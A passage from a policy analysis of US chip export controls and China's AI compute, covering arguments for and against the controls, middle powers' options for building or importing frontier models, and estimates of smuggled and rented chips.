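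These numbers are far below McGuire's three million. Ten companies allowed 100,000 chips each could have bought a million at most, and far fewer reached the mainland. The figure for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would pay for only about 70,000 chips at the H100's original price of $34,000. Either Nvidia sold most of the stored chips in other quarters, it had not yet recorded the sales, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

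A broader rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly targets remote access. BIS had advised in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import.

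Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in US chip rules. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than half of what the Diffusion Framework would have let a middle-group buyer acquire without a licence. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to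 obtain a licence.

The rule also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Framework but keeps part of its approach. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US government believes these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

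Congress may ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that leaders of both chambers had agreed to add this and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. US policy already blocks these sales, but a law would be harder for a president to reverse. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the text came out on 8 December and that the House had not yet voted.

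### The case against the controls

Nvidia argued against conceding the Chinese market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, who said in April 2026 that doing so would be "a disservice to our country". The reasoning is that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei or another domestic designer, and those sales will fund better Chinese chips. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes Huang's long effort to stay welcome in Washington, Taipei and Beijing so that Nvidia could keep selling to China. Huang, the chief advocate of those sales, resigned on 12 November 2026, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, has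 since acknowledged that national security is making "major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The H200 episode only partly supports Huang's argument. Chinese chips took over much of the home market, as James reported. But this happened while the United States was willing to sell H200s and the Chinese government was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, so permission to export was not enough to keep Nvidia's customers.

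The episode also casts some doubt on McGuire's view that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. When better chips were later offered, the Chinese government still kept most of them out. It may be waiting for Blackwell, but a real preference for domestic suppliers now looks more likely than it did in 2025.

This preference predates the controls. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count more than $150 billion of Chinese state support for the chip industry since 2014, eight years before the first ban. Critics can argue that the controls created the preference, and they probably did strengthen it, since a buyer that has lost access once has good reason to look for another supplier.

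CSIS also objects to how the Diffusion Framework treated countries in its middle group. Governments that had supported US policy against China learned that the same controls could apply to them. Poland and the Baltic states were in the same group as Yemen. Malaysia had the most to lose because its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. The cap of 50,000 H100s would have become tighter as chips improved, since about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s provide the same computing power.

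Supporters of the framework replied that few of these countries were serious contenders in AI. CSIS answers that people resent being forbidden to try much more than they resent being unlikely to succeed. It doubts that the middle group would simply side with China, and expects some of these countries to build modest AI industries of their own that depend less on the United States. The framework also gave them a reason to use open-weight models, because it restricted exports of advanced models' weights but exempted published weights. Chinese labs are the leading publishers of open-weight models.

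CSIS acknowledges that the harm was uneven. Some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for every advanced chip, so the framework would have given them easier access. CSIS also concedes that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. The United States never enforced the framework, so nobody knows how the middle group would have reacted. Licences are now required for Malaysia and four other countries, and their reactions will provide evidence on a smaller scale.

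Critics also point out that Chinese firms can get around the controls. Until November 2026 Chinese labs could legally rent advanced chips abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified that a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence, as its parent does. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Blackwell chips without licences for up to 18 months before that, though Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the loophole had ever existed. Smuggled chips probably made up more than a third of the compute in China by the end of 2025.

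Leaks are less clearly a reason to give up the controls. Even with the smuggled chips, China probably had less than a tenth of the world's compute. Supporters of the controls therefore see each leak as a gap to close, and the November rule follows that logic. But each new rule brings more countries and companies under US licensing, which strengthens CSIS's objection. The Chinese government has already called the bills in Congress a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

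### Facts that would decide between the two views

The value of the controls depends largely on how far a lab falls behind when it has fewer chips. If Chinese labs with a tenth of the compute trail by only a few months, and the gap stays that small as models grow, the controls achieve little. If the gap widens each year, McGuire's argument is sound even if the controls cost Nvidia a large market.

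China's own chip output matters just as much. If Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand before 2028 or 2029, the controls will limit what Chinese labs can do until then. If Chinese output catches up earlier, the United States will have given up the Chinese market for a short delay. Even then, critics would have to show that the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking, because the Chinese government was already funding it.

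Exports of Chinese chips would be the best evidence that controls drive third countries towards China, but these exports appear insignificant so far. Large orders for Chinese chips from Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil after the November rule would suggest that CSIS was right. A shift to Chinese open-weight models would be weaker evidence, because they are free and many users would choose them under any export rules.

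It should become clear after February 2027 whether the remote-access rule has worked. Chinese labs that rented chips in South-East Asia will lose that compute, obtain it under licence or find another way to reach it. For the Compute Coalition, the key figure is the American share of new compute. If power shortages are as serious as Phillips-Robins and colleagues fear, that share should start to fall, and it will matter whether the lost projects go to allies, the Gulf or China.

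The two sides also disagree about how long the competition over AI will last. CSIS allows that offending the middle group could be acceptable if AI with human-level general abilities were only two or three years away and its spread were very dangerous. A short lead could then be decisive, and the resentment would come too late to matter much. If the competition lasts for decades, the United States will need willing customers and partners for longer than it can expect to keep its lead in chips.

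## Whether other countries should build frontier models together or bargain for access

The US government controls who may buy the best AI chips through export rules, and in June 2026 it also briefly blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Countries that depend on American AI had little say in either decision. Policy analysts use the term "middle powers" for countries other than the United States and China that have some wealth, talent or industry relevant to AI. Some analysts want middle powers to pool their chips and researchers in a joint developer of frontier models, which are models about as strong as the best available. Others think middle powers should buy foreign models and protect their access by controlling something that American AI companies need.

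### The proposal for a joint developer

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue for building frontier models together. The group of 29 includes several Oxford researchers and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They warn that a country that runs its economy on American or Chinese models risks data theft, worse terms and sudden loss of service, while one that avoids them may fall behind in productivity, science and defence.

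Their economic argument is that training is a fixed cost, while the cost of serving a model grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short version of the proposal, compares training to writing a book and serving to printing copies. Ten countries that share a model pay to train it once, and each can then run its own copies at home. The *Blueprint* compares this option with three others:

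| Strategy | Strength of the models | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Several months behind the best; the seller can restrict access | Vulnerable to denial of service | Low at first |
| Adopt open-weight models | More than six months behind | Some foreign dependence remains | Low |
| Support a national champion | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partial; may need foreign owners | High for each country |
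| Join a multinational developer | Frontier models "achievable" | Shared control and guaranteed access | Shared |

The comparison is biased towards the joint developer because it is based on what the other three have done and what the joint developer is supposed to achieve. Whether the joint developer could achieve this depends mostly on talent and compute.

Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Their sample is the 100 most-cited people with the tag "machine learning" on Google Scholar. The count would include a French scientist who has worked in California for twenty years, as well as someone from a country that would never join the project. Most leading researchers therefore have some tie to a third country, but the figure doesn't show how many would move. Abecassis and colleagues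 believe that high salaries, enough compute and a commitment to responsible development could "call home" a large proportion of them.

The *Blueprint* cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows how governments can share the cost of equipment that none would buy alone. Airbus shows that a European consortium can compete with American industry. But neither had to move as fast as AI developers do. Airbus was founded in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, and CERN had no commercial rivals releasing better machines every few months. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the precedents would need significant adaptation to move fast enough. They propose a few core research sites and a leadership that can act without every member's agreement.

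### The compute that Europe could contribute

Abecassis and colleagues think existing and planned compute would probably be enough to produce frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. Epoch AI's October 2025 record of clusters shows only 79,000 H100e in total for the G7 countries other than the United States, compared with 1.08 million for the United States.

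Europe's best public machine is Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs. Each is about as fast as an H100, so Jupiter has roughly 24,000 H100e. The largest AI site in the United States has about 1.2 million, or 50 times as many. *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, places Jupiter among the world's ten most powerful systems. However, that ranking measures the high-precision arithmetic used in science, and AI companies rarely enter their largest clusters. The *Blueprint* gave 2026 as the expected date for a second large machine, Alice Recoque in France, but EuroHPC JU now expects it in 2027.

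Most of the planned compute would come from AI gigafactories, large data centres that the EU and its member states want to build with private investors. The *Blueprint* counted on five, each with at least 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. If the chips were Nvidia Blackwells at about 2.5 H100e each, the total would be:

5 sites × 100,000 chips × 2.5 = 1.25 million H100e

All five gigafactories together would roughly match the largest American site. With H100s instead of Blackwells, they would have only 500,000 H100e, less than half as much. One Blackwell gigafactory would have 250,000 H100e, slightly more than xAI's Colossus had in March 2025. That would have been enough to train a leading model at the time, but the gigafactories will open at least three years later.

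The EU opened its call for bids to build AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026 and raised the number of sites to "up to seven". The terms are up to €10 billion of public money, at least €20 billion from private investors, and a start within 18 months of signing the contracts (EUbusiness, *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, 2026). The sites are due to operate by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain support plans for the largest sites (Haeck, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, 2026).

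The funding is less certain than the €30 billion headline figure suggests. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion had been committed when the call opened. No one had bid by 22 October, and the EU moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is a poor sign after 76 expressions of interest in 2025, but it does not prove a lack of interest, because consortia often submit such bids at the last moment.

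The gigafactories are also meant to be shared by start-ups, established companies, universities and public authorities. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the tender requires a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", and expresses doubt that the plan will deliver the promised sovereignty. A joint developer would have to displace paying customers or build its own sites.

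Even if all seven sites open on time, they will have a small share of the world's compute. If the world's stock only doubles each year, it will exceed 110 million H100e by mid-2028. Seven sites with 100,000 Blackwells each would then have about 1.5 per cent of it. Chips twice as fast would raise that to about 3 per cent.

Private companies will build most of Europe's new data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, adds up existing and announced sites. It projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with more than a third of that in France. Europe's share of world AI compute would rise from about 5 per cent to 8 per cent in 2028, then fall to just above 5 per cent in 2031 as other regions grew faster. The United States would then have a little under 70 per cent, China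 15 per cent and the rest of the world 11 per cent.

The starting figure may be too high. Europe 2031 puts the world total at 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would bring it to 66 gigawatts by the end of the year. Europe's 2 gigawatts would then be 3 per cent of the total. The later figures assume that companies build most of what they have announced. Measuring in gigawatts makes China's share look larger, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

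In a more ambitious variant, Europe's share of world AI compute reaches 15 per cent by 2031, with the gain coming mainly from the United States' share. Part of this compute would belong to American companies that Europe had persuaded to build there. That part would count towards Europe's share by location, but a joint developer could not simply take it over.

### What a serious attempt would cost

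Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has estimated what it would take to reach the frontier. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, arrives at about $500 billion over four years:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
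| Temporary compute until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Buying up existing AI companies, such as parts of Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that these numbers could be off by a lot and claims only the right order of magnitude. They are still far above those in the *Blueprint*, which projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. The difference is mostly because the *Blueprint* prices one run and one cluster, while Leicht prices a whole lab, including the experiments and the internal use of coding agents that make the next model possible. The *Blueprint* notes that a leading lab may undertake several such projects a year. Since final training runs took less than half of research compute at the labs for which estimates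 exist, Leicht's approach is the better guide to the cost of staying competitive.

The chips in Leicht's plan come to about 7.5 million H100e, six times as much as the five gigafactories. Even this may be too little, since the project's four-year supply would equal about one year of Broadcom's TPU deliveries to Google at their third-quarter 2026 rate.

Leicht's prices also raise doubts about whether the EU's €30 billion can pay for the gigafactories. Leicht allows $92,000 to $100,000 for each chip and its share of the data centre, including a premium for inexperienced builders in a crowded market. At the exchange rate in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), €30 billion is worth about $34 billion. That would buy at most 370,000 chips, about half of the 700,000 needed for seven sites with 100,000 chips each.

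The two plans also differ on talent. Leicht wants about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and a technical staff of about 3,000, most of them from the leading American labs. These people know the labs' unpublished techniques, and citation counts cannot measure that knowledge. Leicht expects this source of knowledge to shrink as labs restrict what each employee can see.

Political support would be harder to find than engineers. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely to join, because Britain, Japan and South Korea rely heavily on the United States for security and might prefer their own deals. The US government could offer any member better terms for leaving, so Leicht wants members to irrevocably commit most of their money in advance.

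Both plans also depend on American chips, as the *Blueprint* admits in two notes. The US government could refuse to export them to a project that aims to end dependence on American models. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield," in which the members would respond to a chip cutoff by withholding chipmaking machines and materials that Nvidia's suppliers need. But a coalition that uses this threat to obtain chips can't easily use it again to obtain access to models, so the joint project would use up much of the bargaining power on which the other strategy depends.

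Leicht thinks that a well-funded project might deploy a frontier model within two years of starting, but he does not expect any group of governments to pay for one. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he added that every six months of delay would raise the price by about $100 billion.

### Importing models and holding a chokepoint

Leicht prefers that middle powers import frontier AI. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete and even lead in adapting it to their governments and economies. Importing would save them the cost of a frontier lab, but they would depend on a foreign supplier for an important input.

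*Import Imperatives*, by Leicht, divides the danger of importing AI into three levels and proposes a remedy for each. A supplier may raise its prices, so buyers should be able to switch between several models. It may also ration access when chips are scarce. Countries can't stockpile AI services as they can oil, so they should buy from data centres in several places, including some at home. In case a supplier cuts off access completely, which is the worst level, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work and a weaker model from a friendly country's lab, such as Mistral, as a fallback. Governments should write these protections into long-term agreements with AI companies, because ordinary subscriptions guarantee very little.

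A contract is worth more if breaking it hurts the supplier, and a country can cause that harm if it controls a chokepoint, a step in the AI supply chain that few firms or countries can perform. The standard example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in AI compute will slow from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of EUV machines. South Korea's high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use in large quantities, is another example of a chokepoint.

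Leicht also looks for chokepoints in the industries that use AI. A model may design a new drug, but someone still has to run the trials and build the factory. European, Japanese and South Korean companies are good at this kind of work, and Leicht wants their governments to stop foreign investors from buying them before their value becomes obvious.

Data centres offer a third form of leverage. A country with spare electricity could host chips for American AI companies on the condition that any model sold in the United States is also sold in the host country. Leicht proposes making these deals with companies rather than the US government, because the companies would then have billions of dollars at stake and would lobby against cutting off the host country's access.

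The value of a chokepoint depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 Carnegie paper by Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, describes four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or otherwise cheap ones.

In "Chokepoint World", Carnegie's scenario of fast progress and a large gap, more compute brings dramatic gains, labs learn to prevent distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and US export controls keep China short of chips. The best models acquire dangerous cyber and military abilities, so the US government has a reason and the means to restrict them. A country with something the United States needs has the best chance of keeping its access. Carnegie's other scenarios are "Tiered Access" (slow progress, large gap), "Transform or Die" (fast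 progress, small gap) and "Adopt for Advantage" (slow progress, small gap).

Winter-Levy and co-authors conclude that chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. A joint developer would be useful in fewer scenarios. If the gap between frontier models and cheap ones is small, members could use the cheap models for most purposes. If the gap is large and progress is fast, members would badly need their own frontier model, but it would also be hardest to build.

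But few countries hold a chokepoint. In their Cambridge study, Liu and Turobov divide the supply chain into 137 elements in 14 layers and record which of 47 countries and territories take part in each. American and Chinese companies are present in most or all layers. Most European countries hold several positions in fewer layers, while Japan has a few positions in many layers. Many countries in South America, Africa, South-East Asia, the Gulf and Eastern Europe appear in only one or two layers.

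Even these counts overstate leverage, because a country can hold a position by supplying something its customers could easily replace. Governments may also overlook their advantages. In 117 policy documents, Liu and Turobov found that four of 137 elements, including subsidies and national datasets, accounted for about a third of all references, while a third of the elements never appeared. The documents focused on visible things such as language models and investment, and tended to miss materials, packaging and networking equipment.

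### Objections to bargaining and to building

Competition economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the bargaining strategy in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She is responding to Leicht's proposal that European manufacturers integrate their factories with American models. Europe would contribute industrial data and expertise, and both sides would supposedly need each other too much to break the deal. Caffarra replies that whoever controls the models and the compute will end up controlling the combined system and taking most of the profit, as American companies have done in cloud computing. She argues that the deal would make Europe's factories dependent on American companies, as its cloud computing already is, and that Europe should build its own compute and software instead.

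Leicht concedes that the United States would still have more leverage than its partners and a reason to build its own versions of their industries, but argues that some mutual dependence is better than none, and that building everything in Europe would mean using worse models for years. Caffarra also disputes that frontier models matter so much, and sees that belief as partly the labs' own marketing. If small specialised models turn out to serve industry well, the case for giving up a lot for access becomes much weaker, as does the case for a $500 billion joint developer.

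Chokepoints also work slowly. An American company can switch off a model overnight, whereas a ban on new lithography machines would leave existing machines and data centres running and take months or years to reduce the supply of chips appreciably. The threat of a ban is therefore better at deterring a long cut-off than a short one. It could also lose its force if the United States drew far enough ahead to manage without its allies. The forum post *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* suggests that allies demand kill switches on American data centres, which would let them destroy the centres if the US government withdrew access. It is hard to imagine a US government agreeing to this, but the proposal shows how difficult it is to make a promise of access binding.

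Abecassis and colleagues object to relying on foreign models because sellers can withdraw closed models and governments may stop companies from publishing open-weight models once these become dangerous enough. Some licences also already forbid military use. Leicht shares much of this concern and also expects open models to fall further behind. The two sides disagree more about whether trying to build a frontier model is worthwhile if the result falls short of the frontier.

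The *Blueprint* says a joint project is worthwhile, since even an unsuccessful one would bring researchers home, create datasets and infrastructure, and strengthen its members' position in negotiations. Leicht thinks building a model some months behind the frontier is no solution, because a second-best model will not be good enough if the United States restricts access to its best ones, and importing is cheaper if it does not. guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, calls *The Moonshot* the best essay on the subject but warns that it could become an argument for doing nothing.

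Leicht's choice between building models and bargaining for access is too strict, because his own import strategy includes a weaker model from a friendly lab as a fallback. Such a model could keep hospitals and ministries running if access to frontier models were cut off. Several governments could jointly fund one for far less than $500 billion, though it would achieve much less than the *Blueprint* aims for. Leicht's warning about national champions would still apply, because a government that has paid for a weaker model will be tempted to make its own companies use it.

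### Countries that work with both blocs

Some governments deal with both superpowers to avoid depending on one supplier. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, while China has set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan joined the American group in June 2026 and became one of 29 founding members of the Chinese one three weeks later, according to Associated Press' *Everyone is hedging* (2026). Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity to offer. Its government has signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley", and Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025.

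Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) discusses the more common choice of aligning with one superpower. Aligning is quick and gives a country advanced technology without the cost of developing it. But the country has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and it may have to accept standards it dislikes. Hedging between the two superpowers reduces that risk as long as both tolerate it.

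The US government has begun to object, with the State Department saying that a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while it substantively engages in initiatives with a competing vision. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that the rivalry gives "swing countries" power because China needs them to build a coalition. They keep that power only as long as they can still choose between the two sides. If the US government enforces its warning, Kazakhstan may have to decide between its seat in the Chinese organisation and its place in the American supply chain.

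## How much AI compute China really has

China can be an alternative supplier of AI compute to other countries only if it has more than its own companies need. The best public estimates suggest that China had about 2 million H100e within its borders at the end of 2025, or 9 to 10 per cent of the world's stock. Chinese companies also rented up to a million H100e in foreign data centres. Nobody has published a full count, so both numbers are sums of estimates that vary widely in quality.

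### Chips by source

The most complete tally is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The table below uses its figures except for smuggled chips, where Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives more detail on individual cases.

| Source | Best estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Accounts of Nvidia and AMD |
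| Chips from Chinese designers | 900,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports, shipment estimates |
| Part of these that Huawei had made abroad through proxies | Up to 700,000 | Unknown | Teardowns, supply-chain research |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Indictments, press investigations |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Reported contracts |

The first, second and fourth rows add up to 2 million H100e in China, and the rented chips bring the total to 3 million. ChinaTalk's own total is lower, at 2.8 million (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), because it uses a lower figure for smuggling.

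Legal imports are the easiest to estimate, since Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China as US rules tightened. ChinaTalk counts about 198,000 A100s bought before October 2022, 237,000 A800s and H800s bought over the following year, and 1.5 million H20s bought up to April 2025. The H20s come to only 224,000 H100e, because each has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed. But they have fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers them arguably better than H100s at serving models. For serving models, legal imports are worth more than 460,000 H100e.

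Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million Nvidia H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington. Those chips would have doubled the compute in China, but the Chinese government kept most of them out.

Huawei's chip designs account for about 700,000 of the 900,000 H100e from Chinese companies. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is second with 70,000. Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports that Huawei made 200,000 AI chips in 2024. Two months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put that figure at 507,000 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI now also uses about 800,000 for 2025. The chips' performance is uncertain too. A 910C's nominal speed is 77 per cent of an H100's, but Blablová and Rahman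 report that DeepSeek's tests found about 60 per cent.

Many of Huawei's AI chips were designed in China but contain silicon made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company. The US had banned TSMC from making chips for Huawei, which got around the ban by ordering through another Chinese firm, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way. Dies are the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic. A 910B contains one die and a 910C two, so the 1.3 million chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 needed about 2 million working dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth failed in packaging. The TSMC dies could have been enough for all of these chips, although Huawei also used dies from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

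The memory was foreign as well. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the die. Chinese firms acquired about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped 7 million of these stacks in December 2024, between the announcement of a US ban and its enforcement. Chinese factories by themselves could therefore have made far fewer chips than Huawei produced in 2025.

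### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways and combined the results. The first method counts chips that indictments and press reports describe as diverted or missing from legitimate supply chains, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that compute. In one, US prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to ship $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to Chinese customers (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, FDD 2026). In the other, the server importer Megaspeed brought in at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

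Epoch AI then adjusts the figure down because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and up because many other cases have probably never come to light. It assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 per cent. This assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give 1.1 million H100e, but discounts for doubtful cases bring the median down to 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

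The second method estimates black-market sales inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, which could be about 200 to 12,000 a year. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Both methods should give the same total, because every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and reaches a buyer. Epoch AI ran each calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges, then averaged the two sets of results, giving more weight to the first. This produced the median of 660,000 and the 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

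Averaging the two methods gives a narrower range than either gives alone, which is justified only if their errors are independent. The errors are probably not fully independent. For example, the chips that Financial Times reporters found on sale in mid-2025 may be among those in the Super Micro indictment. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger.

Epoch AI compares its result with two earlier estimates. One is by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and covers only 2024. The other is ChinaTalk's. The figures below are medians in H100e, with 90 per cent ranges:

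| Year | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | — | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | — | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS originally estimated 140,000 chips. Epoch AI converts them to 103,000 H100e because about a third were probably the weaker A100s, whereas ChinaTalk counts every chip as one H100. The 2025 estimates also differ mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were the faster Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumes fewer.

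The agreement between the three estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS. The estimates also depend heavily on single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro charges became public.

Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the median estimate for all smuggling. Some of those servers may have contained no AI chips, but Malaysia is only one of several smuggling routes.

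Researchers can document far less when they trace individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total. Malaysian officers intercepted 72 servers worth almost as much, $12.9 million, in a single inspection in June 2026, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*.

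Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026 (Epoch AI, *Changelog*, 2026), so Chinese companies' share is higher in newer versions of the data than the 5 per cent first published.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting may be China's largest source of compute, and it is the hardest to measure because cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers. Only some of the contracts are public. ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through the company Aolani Cloud, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to another 15,000 B200s (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). At 2.5 H100e per chip, the two deals total about 130,000 H100e.

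ChinaTalk reached its median of 1 million by adding up known and suspected projects, with an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest item is a cluster that Oracle operates for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure covers reported deals. The upper figure assumes Chinese companies rented all the compute on the commercial rental market that leading American labs don't use. King considers a number near 670,000 more likely.

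These totals probably overstate the position at the end of 2025, because they include projects that were still under construction in spring 2026.

The delay in sending data over long distances is a weak reason to doubt that Chinese labs can use rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk raises it. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another on the same site, and the lab can deliver the training data in advance. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to bring the finished models home (Fortune 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal). Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Chinese companies probably rent some chips inside the United States too, but they have reason to prefer other countries,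 where it is harder for American agencies to watch them.

*Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) cites an October 2026 forecast, reported by the South China Morning Post, that rented compute will grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast predates the US government's November rule on remote access. Many rental contracts run five to seven years, so the rule puts existing supply at risk as well as growth.

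### Official figures and a check from demand

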